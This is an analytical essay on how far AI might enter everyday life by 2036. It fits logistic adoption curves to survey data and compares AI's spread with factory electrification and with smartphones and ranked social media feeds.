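# Could AI dominate everyday life by 2036? The timeline and the evidence

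## What it would mean for AI to dominate everyday life by 2036

Most public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what the systems can do, but forecasters also disagree widely about how far AI will enter ordinary life, including shopping, schoolwork, doctor's appointments and paid work. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues, say in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet.

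The question of whether AI will "dominate" everyday life by 2036 can't be answered until "dominate" is defined. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports, from a national US survey, that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) in August 2026. People spent 5.3% of their work hours using it that month. Someone could use the first figure to argue that AI has already taken over, or the second to argue that it has hardly started.

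### Four measures

Planning and buying a week's food is a useful test case, because nearly every household does it and it involves many small decisions.

*Reach* is the share of people who use a system at all in a given period. For the week's food, it is the share of households that asked an AI system at least one question about meals or groceries that week. A household that only asked what to do with half a cabbage counts as much as one whose system handled all of the week's food. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* put US adoption at 62% in May 2026, with nearly 90% of users reporting weekly use and only a quarter reporting daily use. Reach that month was therefore 62% if any use counts, about 55% if use must be weekly and about 15% if it must be daily.

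*Depth* is the share of people's hours or activities in which the system takes part. Feeding a household involves choosing meals, checking the cupboard, writing a list, comparing prices, ordering and cooking, and a system that only suggests dinners takes part in one of these. At work, depth is much lower than reach. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed US adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted 6.3% of work hours. If those users work average hours, AI assisted about one in six of their work hours. Company data show a similar gap. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, which found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in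 ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

*Delegation* is how much the system decides. At the low end it only gives advice, such as proposing five dinners from which a person picks three. Further up, it fills an online basket that a person checks and pays for. At the high end it acts alone, choosing the shop, paying, and accepting a substitute if milk is out of stock. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), a mathematical model of adoption, describes a similar path in which a user tries a chat, then gets help inside familiar tools, and finally hands work to an agent. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal.

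The last of these steps may take a while. Writing together in Asterisk in 2025, both camps agreed that they would not be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably buy products online at the end of 2029. Their reason was that these systems can make many different kinds of rare errors. Even if a system fills forty-nine out of fifty grocery baskets correctly, a family with a peanut allergy still has to check every basket for peanuts.

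*Dependence* is how much a person or institution loses by refusing or withdrawing the system. A household that uses a meal planner every day may depend on it very little, because it would lose only a few minutes by going back to a paper list. It would lose far more if the local shops had closed and the one remaining seller took orders only from software agents. Even a family that has never opened a chat assistant may depend on AI if its supermarket can no longer restock the shelves without it.

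### Three readings of "dominate"

On the weak reading, AI dominates everyday life when reach and depth are both high. Nearly every household would use AI for most of the work of feeding itself, though a person would still choose the meals and tell the AI to go ahead. The middle reading adds high delegation, so the food would arrive without anyone in the household having chosen it. On the strong reading, people can no longer take back the control they have given to AI. A family that wanted to choose its own meals again might find no way to do so without more expense or disruption than it could bear.

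There is no agreed threshold for how high reach and depth must be for AI to dominate everyday life. Nine in ten people is a reasonable threshold for reach, and half of the relevant hours is reasonable for depth, but 75% of people or a third of the hours would also be reasonable. Choosing the thresholds before looking at the forecast matters more than their exact values.

Each reading adds a condition to the one before, so the middle reading cannot come true before the weak one, nor the strong before the middle. Years or decades could separate them, and the later ones may never come true. Governments can deliberately delay or prevent them. For example, a rule that a person must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect would keep delegation low even in a hospital where every doctor used AI all day. Dependence on its own can also come before the other conditions, since a hospital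 may be unable to function without records software that decides almost nothing.

### Invention, product and diffusion

Predicting that a model will soon be able to plan a week's meals or read a patient's file is different from predicting that households or hospitals will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's history into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research product built on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the product.

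Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair models with benchmarks (standardised tests), products with uplift studies (experiments on how much a tool improves people's work), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence about invention, but it provides little evidence about AI's role in everyday activities such as grocery shopping.

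Even if a model can already plan a cheap, healthy week of meals, a company still has to connect it to the supermarket's stock and a payment system, and provide a way to correct mistakes. Households then have to hear about the product, learn to use it, trust it with money and prefer it to their current way of planning meals, which may take ten minutes and cost nothing. A hospital has more to arrange: access to patient records, privacy rules, staff training and agreement on who is responsible for errors.

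Survey data suggest that such obstacles matter. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares AI use in US occupations with "exposure" scores, which rate how much of a job AI could affect. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8% used AI, against a predicted 61%. The column points to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it. In contrast, about 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, roughly double the predicted rate, apparently because people with freedom in how they work find uses that the scores miss.

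The stages can also be years apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date the breakthrough in computing to the microprocessor of 1971, the first usable products to the personal computers of 1977, and the mass standard to the IBM PC of 1981. In 2003, 56% of employed Americans used a computer at work. For AI, their corresponding stages are the image-recognition system AlexNet (2012), the language model GPT-2 (2019) and ChatGPT (2022). Counting from GPT-2, generative AI reached 45% of workers in seven years, about as fast as the internet and far faster than the personal computer, which took sixteen. The comparison depends on treating GPT-2 as the first usable product. Few people outside research ever used it, and counting from ChatGPT would give under four years.

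### The arithmetic of adoption

Researchers usually describe diffusion with a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at some ceiling. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) gives the standard equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the extent of use, K the ceiling and r the growth rate. Growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to copy, and it slows again near the end because few non-users remain.

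Write p for the share of people who use the technology and set the ceiling at 100%. The equation becomes dp/dt = rp(1 − p), and its solution is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − t0)

where t is the date in years and t0 the date at which p passes 50%. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of users for each non-user. Its logarithm rises by the same amount, r, every year, so the S-curve turns into a straight line, and two readings are enough to draw it.

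*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of employed US adults using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, based on a quarterly survey.

- At 33%, p/(1 − p) is 0.33/0.67, or 0.49, and its logarithm is −0.71.
- At 45%, it is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, with a logarithm of −0.20.
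- The logarithm rose by 0.51 in 1.75 years, so r is about 0.29 a year.
- At 90%, p/(1 − p) is 9, with a logarithm of 2.20. The remaining distance is 2.40, which takes 2.40/0.29, or about 8.3 years.

Use at work would thus reach 90% around mid-2034, comfortably before 2036.

That date depends heavily on which two readings from the survey are used. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the calculation does not test whether adoption follows a logistic curve. Use dipped to 31% in the fourth quarter of 2024, and a line from there to the second quarter of 2026 reaches 90% in 2032. In August 2026, however, Harvard University put use at work at 40.5%, down from 45.2% in the spring. A line from August 2024 to August 2026 has an r of about 0.16 and reaches 90% only around 2043. One weak quarter may mean little, but other surveys also conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that work use fell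 in one and kept growing in two others. Adoption by companies has not been smooth either. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine annual readings of business AI use from 2017 to 2025, and the fit was poor.

The ceiling matters even more. For a ceiling K below 100%, the left side of the formula becomes ln(p/(K − p)), and the original two readings, 33% and 45%, give these results:

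| Ceiling | r per year | Share in spring 2028 | Share in mid-2034 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 59% | 90% | mid-2034 |
| 85% | 0.33 | 58% | 80% | never |
| 70% | 0.40 | 56% | 69% | never |

A lower ceiling makes growth look faster now, because the same rise is a larger share of the possible increase. The three curves stay within about three points of one another until 2028, so today's figures are not enough to determine which ceiling is right.

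Forecasts that assume everyone will eventually adopt a technology can be too high. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that the share of US teachers using AI tools in class rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, and was still only 62% in 2026. A logistic curve fitted to the 2023 and 2025 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, would have given 73% for 2026. Damian Bebell, an education researcher at Boston College, expects 10 to 15% of teachers never to use AI, which implies a ceiling of 85 to 90%. The plateau itself is uncertain, because a survey by the research organisation RAND found AI use for mathematics teaching rising from 45% to 74% over the same year. Computers have a longer record. In the figures that Esposito and Zhang collect, computer use at work rose from 25% in 1984 to 46% in 1993, and the same method would have given about 71%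 for 2003, fifteen points too high.

But a plateau need not be permanent. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which proposes its own framework for measuring AI adoption, argues that a fixed ceiling tends to be too low because new capabilities bring in uses that it left out. Internet use at work stood at 42% in both 2001 and 2003, but later rose well above that level.

All of these dates concern only reach, and only at work. The survey question was "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a person who drafts one email a month with it can truthfully answer yes. Bick, Blandin and Deming track personal use separately in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, which comes closer to everyday life but still measures only reach.

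The same calculation gives a much less certain result for depth. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours that AI assisted rose from about 4.1% to 6.3%. If growth is logistic with a ceiling of 100%, that pace would bring the share to half of all work hours around 2036. Using the August 2026 figure of 5.3% instead would move the date to the second half of the 2040s. This early in the curve, logistic growth is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so the data contain almost no information about where growth will stop. These surveys provide no time series for delegation or dependence to extrapolate from.

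## How electric power spread through factories and homes

People who argue that technology spreads slowly cite the electrification of American factories most often. Manufacturers first ran machinery with electric motors in about 1883, but the great rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s. Narayanan uses this example as an analogy to argue that new technology spreads only as fast as organisations change.

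The economic historian Paul David made electrification a famous case by comparing it with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

### Fifty years of factory power

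The energy analyst Warren Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), tabulated the horsepower that drove machines in US factories, along with indexes of manufacturing productivity. His figures give these shares:

| Year | Electric motors, share of drive capacity | Steam engines, share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
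|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors grew from a twentieth of factory power capacity to more than half in twenty years. Output per hour rose slowly at first, by 14% in the decade to 1909 and 12% in the decade to 1919, then by 72% in the decade to 1929.

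A logistic forecast would have predicted faster adoption than occurred here too. A curve through the 1899 and 1909 shares, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 68% for 1919 and 93% for 1929, both about fifteen points too high.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove all the machines through a system of belts and shafts, which Devine describes in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Belts ran from the engine to line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts ran from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. Just turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or even the factory.

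The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. In 1895 a visitor to the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement near the old engines. One of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill now had cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. This was sensible at the time, because manufacturers knew how to run shafts and belts and had to change only the power source. One Maine shoe factory kept the arrangement until 1962.

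Some manufacturers then tried group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors across perhaps 40 shops and departments. A manager could run one department overtime without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Factories typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

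The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order they were used, and workers spent less time carrying materials. Cranes could travel where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. Operators could also control the speed of each machine more precisely, which improved the quality of the work.

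Factory buildings could change as well. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories with the machines in a line. Materials then moved through the plant faster and more reliably. Firms could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

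In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on electric drive. Output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and firms with disappointing results may have been less likely to report them. Still, the gains were far larger than any saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

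With unit drive, each motor had to be large enough for the heaviest load its machine might place on it, so a factory often bought five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive required. Because the table above counts capacity, the electric share probably overstated how much of the work motors were doing as unit drive spread.

### Why the gains waited for new factories

By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to replace the other methods for nearly all large machine tools, but it became the most common method only during the late 1910s and the 1920s.

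David and Wright blame much of the delay on old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building and a good steam engine would have had to scrap both to get the full benefit of electricity, and the gain rarely justified the loss. Adding a few motors to existing equipment was cheaper, but running old and new machinery side by side made the factory harder to reorganise. Devine notes that electric utilities found it easier to sell to firms building new plants. Many firms finally built such plants in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

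The design of machine tools was another obstacle. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of their products for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for unit drive, but the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign around the motor. A 1928 textbook described only a "trend" towards building the motor into the machine.

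Factories also needed cheap power from outside. The share of their motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Steam turbines had made large power stations more economical, but David and Wright also point to state regulation, which freed utilities from the control of individual towns and helped them build regional networks and attract investors. Real electricity prices then fell substantially, starting around 1914–17.

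Even with cheap power and suitable machines, managers had to work out how to use them. A motor did not raise output unless someone planned its use well, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide free engineering help. The right plan was often unclear. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, wrote that he could not easily choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions.

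Electricity was probably one of several causes of the boom that followed. David and Wright measure the boom by total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined. In US manufacturing, this grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades at less than 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as expected from a technology that every industry used, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. Devine also points to the growth of large companies run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s, the Ford Motor Company took control of its supplies from the mine onwards and cut the time from ore to finished car from 14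 days to 3.4.

British factories electrified under different conditions, so they provide a partial check on the American evidence. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War, and every manufacturing group needed less capital for each unit of output. Electrification seems to have helped in both countries, but the American gain was much larger. David and Wright suggest this was because American firms had more experience adapting to high wages and American high schools supplied workers who could learn new routines easily.

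### Homes and farms

Households had much less to reorganise than factories, but they still had to wait for a connection. According to David, only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and 8% of homes in towns and cities. The share of all homes took roughly two more decades to reach half. These figures count the homes that were connected and don't measure how much electricity they used.

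Farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The main difficulty was the cost of the lines. A mile of wire could serve dozens of customers in a town but only a few farms, so private utilities expected little profit from the countryside. In the mid-1930s, about one in ten American farms had electricity, compared with more than eight in ten non-farm homes.

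In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap loans for rural power lines, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed to build them. By 1950 more than three-quarters of farms had power. Farm incomes also recovered over those years, so the programme was not the only cause. But farmers had waited decades for private companies to connect them, and without public loans many would probably have waited longer.

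### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that the effects of buying a new technology generally take time to appear in official statistics because firms first have to invest in things those statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures, training and better ways of organising work.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, who make 100 units of goods a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units while the firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output. Once it is complete, the ten return to their old jobs and the firm makes 115 units a year, which puts measured productivity 15% above where it started. Part of that rise is a return on the redesign, which statisticians never counted as capital, so they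 now overstate productivity growth after understating it before. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, mentions other early problems with reorganisation: money spent on approaches that fail, old equipment that loses its usefulness, and new goods whose value statisticians struggle to measure. He expects the full set of changes, including new skills, laws and habits, to take decades, and says they are not guaranteed to raise productivity in the end.

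The factory data fit the J-curve only partly. Output per hour grew slowly before 1919 but did not fall from one decade to the next. Output per unit of capital looks more like a J, falling from 70 in 1899 to 49 in 1919 and then jumping to 75. But electricity could not have caused all of the decline, because the index had already dropped from 100 to 78 between 1879 and 1889, when motors supplied almost none of the power.

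The J-curve is also hard to use in a forecast, because weak productivity growth could mean either that firms are still reorganising or that the technology will never help them much. Esposito and Zhang face the same problem with employment. They find no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses up to early 2026. Their model predicts this result at the current stage of adoption, but they point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

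### Is AI likely to spread faster?

Long delays are common, although they have become shorter. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. This lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean that firms reorganise faster once they have it.

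Much of the first stage is already complete for AI. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but utilities did not have more generating capacity than factories and other industrial users until about 1914. AI services, by contrast, run on phones, computers and networks that people already own. Appel and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, add that people can use these services by typing or speaking, without special training.

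Existing networks do much less to shorten reorganisation. A supermarket could add a chat assistant to its website fairly quickly, but that would be like putting an electric motor in the basement of an old mill. To let an agent do all the shopping, the supermarket would still have to change its stock systems and how it handles mistakes. Appel and colleagues, who studied how businesses use Anthropic's models, similarly conclude that complex tasks depend on giving the model the right information, so some firms may first have to spend heavily on modernising their data and changing how they work.

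Firms could still reorganise around AI faster than factories did around electricity, because much of the change involves software and office routines, which cost less to replace than buildings and heavy machinery. Late adopters can also copy earlier ones. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright say this happened because Britain could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes.

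AI might even help firms to reorganise. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI could work out how to use the new technology well, as skilled workers did in earlier transitions. An electric motor could not help anyone to redesign a factory, so if that idea is right, the comparison with electricity would be misleading on the most important point. This is only a possibility for now, and managers would still have to adopt any better procedure that an AI system proposed.

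New firms can avoid this problem by organising around AI from the start, as new factories did around electricity, but they take time to grow. Esposito and Zhang find that American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers on payrolls by 1998. That figure includes all new firms, even those that had nothing to do with computers. If firms founded since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 grew at a similar pace, they would still employ a minority of American workers in 2036. For AI to change most work by then, established firms will have to do much of the reorganising.

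Using the timetable of factory electrification to predict a date for AI would be a mistake. AI assisted about 6% of American work hours in spring 2026, close to the 5% of the power driving factory machinery that electric motors provided in 1899. If AI followed the same path from here, it would reach half of work hours in the mid-2040s. In 1999 David and Wright noted a similar match between computers in the late 1980s and factory motors at the start of the 20th century. They warned against using it to forecast because the resemblance could be a coincidence and the pace of diffusion would depend on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

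## How smartphones and recommendation feeds spread within a decade

Smartphones spread much faster than factory motors. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and within ten years about three-quarters of American adults owned a smartphone. The phones also brought recommendation feeds into people's day. These are streams of posts or videos that software chooses and orders separately for each user. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, and Instagram and Twitter switched from showing posts in date order to ranking them in 2016. Phones and feeds together are the best precedent for anyone who expects AI to take over much of daily life by 2036.

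### Ownership and time

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives a long series of US surveys, from which these readings come:

| Survey | US adults who own a smartphone |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% |
| May 2013 | 56% |
| July 2015 | 68% |
| November 2016 | 77% |
| February 2019 | 81% |
| February 2021 | 85% |
| September 2023 | 90% |
| June 2026 | 91% |

Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and mail between 2021 and 2023, so the new method may account for part of the rise in reported smartphone ownership. Ownership went from 35% to about 45% within a year. Generative AI use at work took nearly two years to rise by a similar amount, although owning a phone is not quite comparable to using a tool for one's job.

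Even for smartphones, a logistic forecast would have been too optimistic. A curve fitted to Pew's ownership figures for May 2011 and May 2013, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 90% in late 2017. Actual ownership was 77% in January 2018 and did not reach 90% in Pew's surveys until 2023. It has stayed at 91% since 2024, and is still only 79% among people aged 65 and over.

Worldwide, the change has been slower and is far from complete. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a report by the mobile operators' association, estimates that 54% of the world's population used the internet on their own smartphone at the end of 2024. Newsbeast's *Mobile internet* (2026), which covers the association's next report, gives 56% for the end of 2025. Unlike Pew's figures, these shares include children. The share of people using mobile internet on any device of their own rose from 33%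 in 2015 to 46% in 2018, but then took six years to rise another 12 percentage points.

A lack of network coverage explains little of the gap. In 2024, only 4% of people lived outside mobile broadband coverage, while 38% had coverage but did not use it. GSMA (2026) names the price of handsets as the biggest barrier in the low- and middle-income countries it surveyed, followed by a lack of digital skills. Newsbeast reports that a basic internet-capable phone cost the poorest fifth of people in such countries 44% of a month's income on average.

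People who could afford phones soon spent a lot of time on them. *Brits spend more time on their mobiles than watching TV set* (2025), from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, puts average phone use at 3 hours 21 minutes a day among people aged 15 and over, slightly more than they spent watching a television set. Ten years earlier, average phone use was 1 hour 17 minutes a day, according to LBB's *Mobile Overtakes TV as Brits Top Screen Time Habit* (2025). The IPA survey covered nearly 6,500 people, according to the BBC's *Brits spending more time on mobile phones than TV*.

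Phone use grew by just over two hours a day, but The Media Leader reports that total screen time grew by only 51 minutes. More than half of the extra phone time probably replaced time on other screens. A technology can spread faster when people can use it for something they already do, such as watching television, than when they have to find new hours for it.

The *Online Nations Report 2025* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, supports the phone figure. British adults with internet access at home spent 4 hours 30 minutes a day online outside work in May 2025, and smartphones accounted for roughly three-quarters of that, or just under three and a half hours. People aged 18 to 24 spent 6 hours 20 minutes a day online.

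Only some of this time goes to feeds. The three apps that most British adults used, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025), were WhatsApp, Facebook and Google Maps. People mainly use WhatsApp for messages and Google Maps for directions. A better guide to the scale is the figure in Reuters' *Britons watch YouTube for 51 minutes a day, regulator Ofcom says* (2025), which is about 5% of a sixteen-hour waking day on a single service whose home page and "up next" list are both recommendations. Some of that viewing still starts with a search or a link from a friend.

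### How a feed chooses

When someone opens a social media app, the software first gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows, and often many more from accounts that similar users liked. There may be thousands. A machine-learning model then predicts how the person would respond to each post, such as how likely they are to like it, comment on it, watch it to the end or hide it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight set by the company and adds up the results to get the post's score. The posts with the highest scores go to the top, usually after the software applies further rules to remove banned material and avoid showing five posts in a row from one account.

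Suppose a company gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a decision to hide the post −50. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of hiding it | Score | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| An argument about parking | 5% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

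With the first set of weights, the argument appears above the photo. If the company halves the weight on comments, the photo moves to the top, even though the posts and the user haven't changed. Facebook made a change of this general kind in 2018, when it began to favour posts likely to start conversations.

The user's response then becomes new training data. Someone who stops to read the parking argument will probably see more arguments, which gives them more chances to stop. The model learns only from responses to what it has shown, so it may never get data showing that the same person would have preferred gardening videos. It also learns from things people do but sometimes regret, such as watching a video to the end.

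Users delegate selection to a ranked feed, which picks a few dozen items from thousands without anyone approving the list before it appears. They still decide which app to open, whom to follow, when to stop, and whether to believe or buy anything. They can also influence the ranking by hiding posts, but they can't see how the software weights posts or which ones it left out.

### Taking the ranking away

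Control over a feed's ranking matters little if the ranking itself has little effect. Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues tested that effect in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), published in *Science*. They recruited consenting users before the 2020 US election and randomly assigned some to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed. The sample included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020, according to the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the study, but the company could not block the findings and the academic lead authors had the final say.

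People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there than people with the ranked feed. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Over the three months, the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

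The experiment is good evidence that ranking affects how people spend their time, and some evidence against the fear that it quickly changes what they believe. The evidence about beliefs is more limited. Three months at the height of a presidential campaign is a short time to change anyone's politics, and many participants had used ranked feeds for years. Their friends also kept the ranked feed, so the experiment could not measure what would happen if a whole country switched away from it. Facebook had also temporarily changed its ranking around the election, so the comparison was not with an entirely normal feed.

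### Paying people to leave

Another experiment helps measure dependence. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 60% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen part of this group to deactivate and compared them with the rest.

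Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average participant. Participants spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported slightly higher well-being. When the four weeks ended and they could return to Facebook, they used it considerably less than the comparison group.

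Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that after people had spent a period without Facebook, the payment they wanted to go without it again fell by 14%. They seem to have overestimated beforehand how much they would miss it. This counts against treating heavy use as a measure of dependence, since a person can spend an hour a day on a service and lose little by giving it up.

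But the study excluded the roughly 40% of users who wanted more than $102 to quit, who may be the people who depend on Facebook most. Participants also quit individually, for a month, knowing that their accounts and contacts would remain. A small business that finds its customers through Facebook would lose much more.

Phones are harder to give up than any one feed. Pew finds that 16% of American adults own a smartphone but have no home broadband, and the share is 29% in households with incomes below $30,000. Without a phone, many of these people would lose their main connection to the internet, and with it job applications, banking and school messages.

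### Why it happened so quickly

People could adopt smartphones individually. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to redesign a building and retrain the workforce, but a person could buy a phone and use it the same day. Social apps do become more useful as friends join, but that gave people a reason to persuade one another to join without a manager coordinating it.

Feeds required even less from users. When Instagram replaced date order with ranking, it changed the default on an app people had already installed, so nobody had to learn a new product or decide to trust it. Much of the spread of machine selection came from decisions by a few companies, so counting individual adopters would have been a poor way to forecast it.

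Mistakes also did little harm. A viewer could swipe past a dull video in a second, so a feed could be wrong most of the time and still be worth using. A mistake in the grocery order could be dangerous for the family with the peanut allergy. Because a bad recommendation did so little harm, companies could also experiment on millions of people and use their responses to improve the ranking.

No doctor, teacher, lawyer or other professional had to approve each recommendation, and companies did not need a licence to release a new ranking model. The harms that critics later described, such as lost sleep or exposure to material about self-harm, built up over many viewings and were hard to trace to a single recommendation.

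Finally, advertising paid for the service, so users could join for free. Meta, which earned about 98% of its revenue from advertising in 2024, had a strong reason to increase the time they spent on it. The handset was the one large cost users had to pay themselves, and it still limits adoption in poor countries.

Some uses of AI share these conditions. Asking a chat assistant for a dinner idea is cheap and private, and a bad answer is easy to ignore. Letting software pay for the food or choose a patient's medicine is different, so the rapid spread of feeds is weak evidence of how quickly people will accept such uses.

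### What governments did afterwards

Lawmakers mostly acted after nearly everyone had a phone. The European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, seventeen years after Facebook launched its News Feed. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version without profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Such a feed could show the newest posts or those most popular in the user's country. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language.

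The law lets people choose a feed without profiling but does not make it the default, so a user who never opens the settings will keep the profiled feed. Even users who switch may find that their choice does not last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect Dutch users' choice of another feed, after finding that its apps had returned them to the profiled one.

Australia went further for children. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Courts can fine companies up to A$49.5 million for breaking the law, but children and parents face no fines. Because the limit applies to accounts, children can still watch YouTube without logging in, and some will get past the age checks.

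### Which reading of "dominate" this case meets

Smartphones in the United States pass the nine-in-ten threshold for reach, and social media in Britain comes close. Greenberg, in *How Are UK Adults Spending Their Time Online?*, cites Ofcom research in which 89% of adult internet users used social media. Depth of use is much lower. British phone use of 3 hours 21 minutes a day is about a fifth of a sixteen-hour waking day, and feeds account for only part of it. Even 18-to-24-year-olds, who spend 6 hours 20 minutes a day online across all devices, are online for only 40% of the waking day. If the threshold for depth is half of people's hours, phones and feeds fall short of the weak reading for everyday life as a whole.

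They do meet it within a smaller part of life. On apps built around a ranked feed, nearly all users let software choose most of what they see, without it asking them. This also satisfies the middle reading for the choice of what to look at next on those apps. This shift took about ten years, and few people deliberately decided to hand that choice over.

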